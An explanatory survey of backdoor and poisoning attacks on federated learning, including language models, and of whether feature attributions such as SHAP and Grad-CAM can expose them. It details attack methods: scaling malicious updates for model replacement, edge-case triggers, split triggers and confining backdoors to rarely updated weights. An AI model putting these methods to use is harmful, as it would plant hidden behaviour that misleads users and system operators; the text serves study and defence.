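# Backdoor attacks on federated learning and whether model explanations can detect them

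## Federated learning, backdoors and model explanations

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many separate owners. Phones can jointly improve a keyboard's word suggestions, or hospitals a diagnostic model, without anyone gathering the messages or scans. A coordinating server sends the current model to the participants, each participant trains it further on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) gave the technique its name and its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

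The arrangement depends on the participants' honesty. A malicious participant can train the model to behave normally on nearly all inputs but give an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular mark or feature appears. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. The server cannot search the training data for signs of it because it never receives that data. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the server use existing tools for explaining neural networks to examine what each participant's model relies on when it makes a prediction. Whether this catches backdoors is an open question.

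### One round of federated averaging

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training means nudging the weights so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging, splits this work into rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the weights $w_t$, picks a random fraction of the participants and sends $w_t$ to each of them. Participant $k$ divides its $n_k$ examples into small batches and takes one step of gradient descent for each batch $b$:

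$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error on the batch, the gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. After one or more passes through its data the participant returns its new weights, $w^k_{t+1}$. The server then takes a weighted average,

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

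where $n$ is the number of examples that the averaged participants hold between them. The difference $w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ is the participant's update. Averaging the updates and adding the result to $w_t$ gives the same shared model.

Suppose the model has a single weight, now at 0.50, and three participants with 100, 300 and 600 examples return 0.80, 0.40 and 0.55. The new weight is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.53. The first participant's training raised the weight by 0.30, but it holds a tenth of the data, so it contributes only 0.03 to the change.

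The formula relies on participants to report truthfully how much data they have. If the first one claims 900 examples instead of 100, its share rises from a tenth to a half and the new weight becomes 0.65. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, notes that some researchers give every participant an equal share for this reason. With equal shares, the new weight in the example would be 0.58. Participants then gain nothing by lying about how much data they have, but one with very little data influences the result as much as one with a great deal.

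Averaging the weights of several neural networks does not generally produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two models that recognise handwritten digits and found that the result was poor if the models had started from different random weights, but had a lower error than either model if they had started from the same random weights and then trained on different examples. Federated averaging also gives participants a common starting point, since they all begin each round from the same shared model.

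### What the server cannot see

Federated learning is designed to keep participants' data off the server, so the server receives a list of numbers with no record of how they were produced. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) stress in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that existing systems do not check whether a participant trained the model correctly or what data it used.

Updates are not perfectly private either. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose input is a list of the words in a text. The non-zero entries of its gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, so it cannot examine them individually.

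Suspicious updates are also hard to recognise because participants' data differ, and honest updates differ with them. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of variation. Labels differ when hospitals specialise in different diseases and so have different mixes of diagnoses. Inputs differ when smartphones in cities and in the countryside photograph different scenes. The amount of data differs when some devices store more examples than others. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that detectors which look for outliers may fail to separate this natural variation from an attack. A hospital that treats a rare disease will send an unusual update every time, and its update may be the most valuable one in the round.

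Researchers usually have to create this unevenness artificially. The common method draws each participant's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. Smaller values of its parameter α make the mixes more uneven. Dao and colleagues use 0.5 and list earlier papers with values from 0.2 to 0.9, so two papers' results on uneven data may come from quite different conditions. A few data sets have natural divisions, such as handwriting sorted by writer.

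### Backdoors and triggers

Backdoors in neural networks predate their use against federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays a contractor to train a model and accepts it if it scores well on test examples the customer has held back. A dishonest contractor can pass that test with a model that contains a backdoor. Gu et al. trained a classifier of US road signs that identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than 1%.

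The sticker is the trigger, the pattern or property of an input that activates the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish pixel-pattern triggers, which require the attacker to alter the digital image, from semantic triggers, which are features of the scene itself. In one of their examples, the model labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, so a user can activate the backdoor unintentionally with an unaltered photograph of such a car. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a face-recognition lock that opens for any man wearing glasses.

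An attacker wants two things at once, and researchers measure them separately. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. It has to stay high or somebody will investigate. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that involve several malicious participants, write it as

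$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(x \oplus g) = y^* \;\middle|\; y \neq y^* \,\right]$$

where $f$ is the shared model, $x \oplus g$ is the input with the trigger added, $y$ is the true class and $y^*$ the attacker's target. The condition on the right leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway, since a correct answer on those would count as a success. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that much of this research uses, has 1,000 test images in each of ten classes. If the target is "bird", the tester adds the trigger to the 9,000 images of other things. Should the model call 8,100 of them birds, the attack success rate is 90%.

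A high attack success rate does not prove on its own that anyone planted a backdoor. Dao and colleagues tested triggers that the attacker optimises against the shared model, and found success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning had begun. The optimised pattern already resembled the target class closely enough to fool a clean model. The increase above that starting rate is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

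Backdoors also fade as honest participants keep training the shared model, so many papers report a third measure, the backdoor's lifespan. Dao and colleagues measure it as the number of rounds after the attack ends during which the success rate stays above 50%.

### Untargeted poisoning and label flipping

In untargeted poisoning, a malicious participant tries to make the shared model worse at everything instead of planting a backdoor. A participant in a medical project might fill its training set with noisy scans so that the shared model misdiagnoses patients of all kinds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls these availability attacks in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and notes that they usually show up in routine performance figures because the damage is large and general.

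In label flipping, attackers change the labels of their training data but not the inputs. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, had malicious participants relabel all their pictures of one class as another, for example aeroplanes as birds, and then train as usual. They simulated 50 participants, with five taking part in each of 200 rounds, and varied the malicious share from 2% to 50%. When 40% of participants were malicious and relabelled dogs as cats, the shared model no longer recognised any dogs. Its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because nine of the ten classes were not under attack.

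That makes label flipping harder to notice than general sabotage, but it is still easier to detect than a backdoor. A model attacked by label flipping misclassifies ordinary pictures of dogs, so anyone with a few labelled dog pictures can see the failure, and an explanation of the model's wrong answer on one of them explains the error itself. A model with a backdoor classifies the same pictures correctly and makes its error only when the trigger is present, and the server normally does not have the trigger. A detector that works against label flipping may therefore miss a backdoor.

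Papers use these terms inconsistently. *FedNIA* (2025), which proposes a defence, treats corrupted samples, flipped labels and backdoors as three separate threats, while Wan and colleagues list label flipping among the backdoor attacks. In an experiment reported by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, two fake participants "inserted a backdoor" that made the shared model read 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s. The description mentions no trigger, and the model misreads nearly every 1, so under the stricter usage this is label flipping. A claim that a method "detects backdoors" needs checking against what the experimenters planted.

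### What the attacker controls

Papers on poisoning begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and know. Tolpegin and colleagues assume that each malicious participant can change only its own training data, which is called data poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that malware has taken over a phone's learning software. Their attacker can choose the training data, set the training procedure, edit the finished weights before sending them (for instance by scaling them up), and change tactics from round to round. Interfering directly with the training or the weights is called model poisoning. In both cases, the attacker controls neither the server's method of combining updates nor the training of honest participants.

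Attackers also differ in how much they know. *XFED* (2026), a paper on untargeted attacks, distinguishes full knowledge, where the attacker has the code and data of every participant, from partial knowledge, where the attacker has the code and data of only the participants it controls. Partial knowledge is far more plausible when the participants are phones that belong to strangers.

The settings in *BackFed* are reasonably representative of common practice. The attacker controls 10% of the participants, who may cooperate, and knows neither the other participants' data nor the server's rule for combining updates. The attack begins after the shared model has finished its main training and lasts 300 rounds. Honest training then continues for another 300. For CIFAR-10, the server selects ten of the 100 participants each round.

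How hard it is to control ten per cent of the participants depends on the system. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ten per cent is ten simulated participants. In the benchmark's largest data set, which comes from 83,293 Reddit users, it would be more than 8,000 people's devices. Federated learning among organisations, called cross-silo, may involve only a handful of members, so a single dishonest one could exceed ten per cent.

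Lian and colleagues stress that only the participants selected for a round affect it, and that most of the nineteen attack papers they reviewed report only how many participants the attacker controls, not how many take part. If ten of 100 participants are malicious and ten are selected at random each round, a round includes one malicious participant on average, and about a third of rounds include none. Some papers instead force every malicious participant into every round, which makes the attack stronger than it would be under random selection.

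Backdoor attacks also differ in timing. In a multi-shot attack, the malicious participants submit poisoned updates over many rounds. In a single-shot attack, they act in one round, usually near the end of training, and enlarge their updates so that the backdoor survives averaging. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the multi-shot attack as more realistic because it needs no privileged access to the training process.

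Dao and colleagues assume that the defender is an honest server that can read each update but has no clean data of its own. They think a server with such data would contradict federated learning's promise of privacy. This assumption matters for explanations because an explanation always concerns a model's answer to some input, so the server needs a source of inputs.

### Feature attribution and SHAP

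A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much that part contributed to the model's output. The parts may be the columns of a table, the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. A server can use a participant's update to rebuild that participant's model, feed it an example (a probe input), compute the attributions and compare them with those from the other participants' models.

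Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the features. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the subset $S$ have their actual values and the rest vary as they do in a set of background examples. The score of feature $i$ is

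$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$. The fraction weights each subset so that $\phi_i$ is the average of this change over all orders in which the features could become known.

Two features can be ordered in only two ways, and each order counts for one half. Suppose a toy model scores how much a road sign looks like a speed limit sign, based on its shape and whether it has a sticker. The model contains a backdoor. It gives 0 to an octagon without a sticker and 1 to everything else. The background examples are ordinary signs without stickers, half octagons and half rectangles.

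Now explain the score of 1 for a stop sign with a sticker. With nothing known, the average output is 0.5. If only the shape is known, the output is 0, because the background signs have no stickers. If only the sticker is known, it is 1, and with both known it is also 1. So

$$\phi_{\text{sticker}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.75$$

$$\phi_{\text{shape}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = -0.25$$

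The scores add up to 0.5, the gap between the model's output of 1 and the starting average of 0.5. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that the Shapley formula is the only additive scoring rule that has this property, gives absent features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when a model comes to depend on that feature more. In the example, the attribution exposes the backdoor because the sticker, which should be irrelevant, has the largest score.

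For a stop sign without a sticker, the same model gives −0.5 for the shape and 0 for the sticker. A model without a backdoor that uses only the shape also gives −0.5 and 0, so someone who explained both models only on clean signs would find no difference between them. The toy model doesn't establish whether this holds for real networks, where the same weights process every input and planting a backdoor may change how the network handles ordinary ones.

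Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. A table with 20 columns has about a million subsets. In practice, programs estimate the scores from a sample of subsets, or first group the pixels of an image into larger patches. The scores also depend on the choice of background examples, which defines what it means for a feature to be missing.

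### Grad-CAM

For images, many defences use *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which needs less computation. It produces a heat map of the regions that raised the score of a chosen class. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector, or channel, outputs a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM usually uses the last of these layers, where the patterns are closest to whole objects and their parts but the grid still preserves position.

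The first step finds out how much each channel matters to the class. Let $y^c$ be the score of class $c$ and $A^k_{ij}$ the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$. The gradient of $y^c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ measures how much the score would rise if that value rose slightly. Averaging over all $Z$ positions gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

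The second step adds the feature maps together using these weights, then replaces every negative value with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose one channel has the value 1 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.6, while another has the value 2 in the bottom right and a weight of −0.3. The weighted sum is 0.6 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right, and the heat map keeps only the positive value. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other classes. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

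The resulting map is coarse because, in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer has a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which a program stretches over the whole image. The map can show that a model is responding to a corner rather than the car in the middle, but it cannot outline a trigger a few pixels wide. It also shows only what raised the score for the chosen class on that image, so a map for a clean picture of a car has no trigger to highlight.

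### Counting catches and false alarms

Whatever method a server uses to compare explanations, it then flags or accepts each participant. Two rates measure how accurate these decisions are. The true positive rate, which some papers call recall, is the share of malicious participants that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest participants that it flags by mistake. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a participant usually lowers both rates.

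A detector's true positive rate and false positive rate mean little on their own. Suppose ten of 100 participants are malicious, and a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags eight attackers and nine honest participants, so most of the participants it excludes are honest. Dao and colleagues found a more extreme case among existing detectors, which compare updates without using explanations. On CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator caught every malicious update in one type of attack, but only 13.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious. They also measure false alarms separately in rounds with no attacker, which is sensible because there are so many such rounds. Each false alarm deprives the shared model of some honest data, and when data is unevenly distributed, the loss most affects participants whose data nobody else has.

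## The case that a few participants can plant a lasting backdoor

Backdoors may be a consequence of federated learning's basic design rather than a flaw that better software could fix, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued in 2018. A system that enrols millions of phones cannot guarantee that every participant is honest, yet it lets each selected participant change the shared weights. Training also continues after the model is deployed, so a malicious participant that misses one round will get another chance. If each round randomly selects ten of 100 participants, the chance that a single malicious participant misses 44 rounds in a row is below 1%.

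Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the shared model carries the backdoor for even one round, because a security hole is dangerous even if somebody later closes it. Much of the later work set a stricter goal, which was to keep the backdoor in the model after the attacker had left.

### Why averaging dilutes a backdoor and scaling restores it

The simplest attacker behaves like an honest participant with bad data. It mixes ordinary examples with backdoor examples that carry the attacker's chosen label, trains as usual and sends in the update. Suppose the server picks ten participants and gives each an equal share. If $u_i$ is the update from participant $i$, the new shared model is

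$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} u_i$$

Participant 10 is malicious. Its training has produced weights $X$, which handle ordinary inputs well and contain the backdoor. If it sends the plain difference $X - w_t$, the result is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}(X - w_t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{9} u_i$$

The attacker has moved the shared model only a tenth of the way to $X$. Suppose one weight is 0.50 and the backdoor requires it to be 0.90. The attacker's update is 0.40, and if the other nine updates cancel out, the weight ends the round at 0.54. Honest participants start the next round from 0.54 and may push the weight back.

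The attacker can calculate what it should have sent. Setting $w_{t+1}$ equal to $X$ and solving for its own update gives

$$u_{10} = 10\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{9} u_i \;\approx\; 10\,(X - w_t)$$

The approximation leaves out the honest updates, which the attacker cannot see. Bagdasaryan and colleagues justify this by arguing that these updates mostly cancel out near the end of training. By then the model has learned what the participants' data have in common, so the remaining updates reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data. In the example, the attacker sends 4.0 instead of 0.40, and averaging moves the weight to 0.90. If the honest updates add up to 0.2 instead of zero, the weight becomes 0.92.

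This is model replacement. The factor of ten is the inverse of the attacker's share of the average, so it changes when the server weights participants by the amount of data they hold. Some servers also damp every round with a step size of their own. With $N$ participants in total and a server step size $\eta_s$, the rule becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta_s}{N}\sum_i u_i$$

and the attacker needs a factor of $N/\eta_s$. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments $N$ was 100 and $\eta_s$ was 1, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100 although only ten participants took part in each round. An attacker that does not know these values can use a smaller factor. The replacement is then partial, but the backdoor still worked well in their tests.

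*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) points out that scaling gives the update an unusually large norm, so norm clipping stops this basic form of the attack.

### What one malicious participant achieved

The first experiments used semantic triggers in CIFAR-10 photographs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to make the model label three kinds of car as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Only the attacker had training pictures of these cars. One malicious participant acting in one round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. Without scaling up its update, the same participant failed to plant the backdoor. In longer runs, the attacker acted whenever the server happened to pick one of its participants. An attacker who scaled up its updates did as well with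 1% of participants as an attacker who only poisoned data did with 20%.

The near-perfect score comes from a narrow test. CIFAR-10 has only 30 suitable green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of striped walls. The researchers held back three pictures of each kind and made 1,000 test images by rotating and cropping them, so it is unclear how the model would classify green cars in general. The researchers got similar results with a pixel pattern, which a tester can add to any picture, but the attacker then needed 20,000 ordinary images to stop its model from classifying almost everything as a bird.

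The second task was next-word prediction for 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 of them in each round. One of the backdoors made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An attacker who used model replacement and controlled 0.01% of the users, about eight people, reached a mean success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The server would pick one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds, so a single selection had a large effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two figures for how many participants data poisoning needs to do the same. The figure is 400 in their introduction, which is fifty times as many as model replacement needed, and 2.5% of users, or roughly 2,000, in their results.

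Backdoors planted late in training tended to last a long time. Early in training, the honest participants' updates are large and agree with one another, and they quickly overwrote the backdoor. The striped wall worked better as a trigger than the green cars, probably because the honest participants' pictures look more like the green cars, so ordinary training corrects the error.

### A targeted attack without a trigger

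*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker with a narrower aim. Ten participants train a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and all ten take part in every round. One of them wants the shared model to classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker.

This attack adds no trigger to the picture and is not meant to change how the model classifies any other sandal. The attacker therefore has to know in advance exactly which input the model should get wrong, whereas a trigger works on inputs the attacker has never seen. The defender has no recurring pattern to search for. Many papers group this attack with trigger-based attacks, but evidence about one kind may not apply to the other.

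The arithmetic is close to that of model replacement. The malicious participant starts from the shared weights $w_t$, trains on the chosen picture with the wrong label until it has weights $\tilde{w}$, and sends

$$u = \lambda\,(\tilde{w} - w_t), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is its share of the average, here one tenth. Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiply the whole update, including the part that keeps the model good at its main task. Bhagoji and colleagues multiply only the part that serves the wrong answer. By the second round, the shared model called the sandal a sneaker with a confidence of 0.63, and by the fourth with 0.99, while its general accuracy still rose to a good level. An attacker that estimated the other participants' updates from the previous round got there sooner, with a confidence of 0.82 in the second round.

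Data poisoning alone also failed here. Bhagoji and colleagues added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal picture to the malicious participant's roughly 6,000 ordinary training pictures, and the shared model still classified the sandal correctly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the sandal attack needs its malicious participant in every round and does not converge on large networks. Bhagoji and colleagues reply, in effect, that model replacement is ineffective until the shared model has nearly finished training. The Reddit results partly support this point, since early backdoors faded fast. Both groups found that attackers can train their updates to look inconspicuous. Bhagoji and colleagues add that explanations of the clean and poisoned models were nearly impossible to tell apart by eye.

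### Inputs that honest participants rarely see

The observation that green cars fade faster than striped walls suggests a general strategy. If honest training erases a backdoor by supplying correct examples of similar inputs, the attacker should choose inputs for which honest participants have almost no examples. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, made this precise. They call a set of labelled inputs a $p$-edge-case set if every input $x$ in it satisfies

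$$P_X(x) \le p$$

for some small $p$ greater than zero, where $P_X$ is the distribution from which the system's inputs come. The attacker may give these inputs any label it likes. The definition excludes a probability of exactly zero because a server can recognise wholly foreign inputs more easily than rare ones.

Wang and colleagues built such sets for five tasks. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. The other sets contained photographs of people in traditional Cretan dress with an unrelated label, positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos with a negative label, and sentences about Athens with unflattering endings. In simulated systems with 200 to 80,000 participants, an attacker that controlled 0.5% to 1% of them could plant the backdoor in every task.

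Their attack also shows that data poisoning can work. A malicious participant planted a working backdoor by training in the ordinary way on poisoned data containing edge-case inputs, without altering the weights afterwards. An attacker therefore needs to control only the data a phone learns from and doesn't have to rewrite its learning software. The attack was weak when the attacker's data contained too few edge-case examples, which Wang and colleagues suggest may explain the earlier failures. It was also weak when the data contained only edge-case examples.

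The attack's dependence on rare inputs is also a weakness. When Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of the airline pictures, correctly labelled, the attack became less effective. It still worked fairly well when honest participants held half the pictures, but less well when they held 90%. Because an edge-case backdoor targets rare inputs, it also affects few people, but Wang and colleagues consider it dangerous because those people often belong to small groups, such as an ethnic minority or people with an unusual handwriting style.

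They support the experiments with a theorem about adversarial examples, inputs with a small change calculated to make a model err. If someone can fool a network on each rare input with a change no larger than $\varepsilon$, then under certain conditions a modest change to one layer's weights produces the same errors on the unaltered inputs. Let $W$ be that layer's weights before the change, $W'$ the weights after it, and $D_{\text{edge}}$ the set of rare inputs. The bound is

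$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's activations, a measure of how distinct the network's internal responses to different examples are. The proof looks for a weight change that has no effect on any ordinary example and imitates the adversarial change on every rare one. This is a system of linear equations, and it has a solution if the activations are linearly independent. Defending against all backdoors is then at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which nobody knew how to do.

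However, linear independence is a demanding condition, because it requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples. A data set of 50,000 pictures would need a layer of at least 50,000 units. Wang and colleagues also prove that checking whether a network agrees with a correct labelling on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. This worst-case result doesn't rule out a detector that finds most of the backdoors attackers actually plant.

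### A trigger divided among attackers

An attacker who controls several participants can split a backdoor trigger among them. In *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) used a trigger made of four small bars. Each malicious participant trained on pictures containing only one bar, and the researchers then tested the shared model on pictures containing all four. The complete trigger had a higher success rate than any single bar, even though no participant had trained on it.

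Xie and colleagues compared splitting a trigger among four attackers with giving one attacker the complete trigger, keeping the total number of altered pixels about equal. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the four attackers sent scaled updates in turn, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker sent one in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still had a success rate of 89%, compared with 21% for the complete trigger. They concluded that splitting a trigger makes a backdoor more effective and more persistent, and many later attacks built on the idea.

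The comparison changes two things at once, because the divided attack splits the trigger and also uses four attackers, who send four poisoned updates instead of one. Lian and colleagues later separated these effects in 875 training runs, comparing one attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers who each had the complete trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. Going from one attacker to several raised the success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning.

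They also reproduced the staggered, scaled attack on CIFAR-10. After 100 rounds of honest training, attackers who divided the trigger kept 8.5 points more of their success rate than a single attacker, which agrees with Xie and colleagues. But four attackers who each used the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more than the single attacker, and one attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the advantage that researchers had credited to splitting the trigger therefore came from the number of poisoned updates.

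The same holds for a more elaborate way of dividing the trigger. FCBA, a 2024 attack, gives 14 attackers different combinations of four trigger pieces. When Lian and colleagues tested this kind of allocation on CIFAR-10, using 14 attackers instead of one added 48.7 points at the end of the attack and 58.2 points after 100 honest rounds. Giving the attackers combinations of pieces instead of the complete trigger added 1.0 and 9.1 points.

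Splitting the trigger changes what the model learns. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece had a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. None of the models needed all four pieces. A split trigger is therefore closer to several separate triggers than to one that the server assembles by averaging, and a defence that passes a test with the complete trigger may still leave a piece that works on its own.

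The two studies disagree about where to place the pieces of the trigger. Xie and colleagues found that the attack worked poorly with the pieces in the four corners of the picture, and suggested that a convolutional network cannot connect marks so far apart. Lian and colleagues found that splitting the trigger helped most when the pieces were in the corners. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, the divided trigger beat the complete one by 16.6 points in that layout, but trailed it by 9.6 when the pieces were close together. If single pieces work on their own, the attack does not depend on the network connecting them, which weakens Xie and colleagues' explanation. The settings also differed, since Xie and colleagues tested corners with scaled updates, and Lian and colleagues with unscaled ones from participants that the server picked at random. Lian and colleagues added the corner runs, with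 five repetitions each, after seeing their main results, and describe them as exploratory.

### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

A backdoor planted in one round is of little use if honest training removes it before anyone uses the model. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this removal using a model that differs from the attacker's in a single weight, which the attacker has set to the value the backdoor needs. If that weight also matters to the main task, honest participants will eventually send updates that move it back, so the backdoor is less likely to have survived with each round that passes.

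Honest participants do not change all weights equally. Most of the length of a typical update comes from a small share of the weights, and the rest hardly move. Neurotoxin confines the backdoor to the weights that hardly move. The attacker takes the shared model's last overall change, $g$, as a forecast of the next one. If $T_k(g)$ is the set of the $k$ per cent of weights that changed most, the attacker trains on its poisoned data under the constraint

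$$u_j = 0 \quad \text{for every weight } j \text{ in } T_k(g)$$

Neurotoxin puts the backdoor in weights that honest participants change little, whereas edge-case attacks use data that those participants lack. In a network of ten million weights, a $k$ of 1% excludes 100,000 and leaves 9.9 million for the backdoor. A small $k$ worked best because a larger one made the backdoor too hard to learn.

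Zhang and colleagues measured each backdoor's lifespan, again with a success rate of 50% as the threshold. Their main task was next-word prediction on Reddit posts with 8,000 simulated participants. The attacker controlled one participant in each round it joined, and the server applied norm clipping throughout. In the headline experiment, an ordinary backdoor dropped below 50% after 11 rounds and one planted with Neurotoxin after 67. They then shortened a trigger phrase from three common words to one:

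| Trigger and setting | Rounds with an attacker | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words, 10 participants per round | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two words, 10 participants per round | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One word, 10 participants per round | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Three words, 100 participants per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |

The advantage is greatest for the single word, which ordinary training corrects fastest because honest participants type it all the time. In the run with 100 participants per round, the attacker sent only 150 of the 300,000 updates, or one in 2,000.

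These lifespans are longer than the ordinary attack's but short for a system that trains for thousands of rounds. Whether a backdoor that survives 150 rounds counts as lasting depends on how many rounds pass before the operator releases the model and whether the attacker can return. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who controls fewer than 1% of participants can return often enough to keep a backdoor in the model indefinitely. Evidence on persistence is thin, since twelve of the nineteen studies of coordinated attacks that Lian and colleagues reviewed did not report what happened to the backdoor once only honest participants were training.

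Independent support for Neurotoxin is also weak. Lian and colleagues' own version did worse than an ordinary single attacker, though they warn that they may have tuned it less well than the original. Some of the original tests also do not meet the stricter definition of a backdoor, which requires a trigger. In several image tasks, Zhang and colleagues used label flipping, relabelling 512 pictures of one class as another without adding a trigger.

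### Triggers optimised during training

In most of these attacks, the attacker chooses a trigger at the start and keeps it. The attacker can also adjust the trigger, for instance by changing the pixels of a pattern until the model responds to it strongly. At first, attackers did this using their own local models, the only ones they could train. According to *A3FL* (2023), such a trigger works much less well on the shared model, because averaging with honest updates produces a different network from the one the attacker designed the trigger for. The success rate also drops quickly once the attacker stops taking part.

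*A3FL* (adversarially adaptive backdoor attacks to federated learning) therefore adapts the trigger to the way the shared model changes during training. The attacker searches for weights that respond to a given pattern, and also for a pattern that will still work after other participants have updated the model. The backdoor then depends less on the weights and more on the input. In the extreme case the pattern fools even a clean model, as some patterns did in Dao and colleagues' tests.

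A network's architecture may also affect how well it retains a trigger. In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly each layer responds to a change in the input. They divide a network's total response to a fractal pattern, which repeats at several scales, by its response to a conventional trigger. They report that this ratio correlates strongly with attack success and that networks with several parallel signal paths retain the fractal pattern best. In their review, Lian and colleagues record no measurement for this attack after the attackers stop, so the evidence is more about planting a backdoor than keeping it.

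### Language models

Backdoors can be harder to overwrite in text models than in image models. A word-prediction network stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit model, embeddings made up 94% of all weights, and each participant changed only the embeddings of words that occurred in its own posts. If a trigger contains rare words, most honest participants never change the weights it depends on. As a result, the word-prediction backdoors did not show a sudden drop in success rate after the attack, unlike the image backdoors.

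Word frequency also affects how large an update the attacker needs. To make the model predict "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is", Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised this to 89.5, and replacing it with the common "amazing" lowered it to 37.3. When they kept "delicious" but changed "is" in the trigger to the much rarer "tastes", a length of 26.7 was enough. A backdoor is therefore easiest to plant when its trigger is unusual and its target word is common, and honest users are also least likely to come across such a backdoor by chance.

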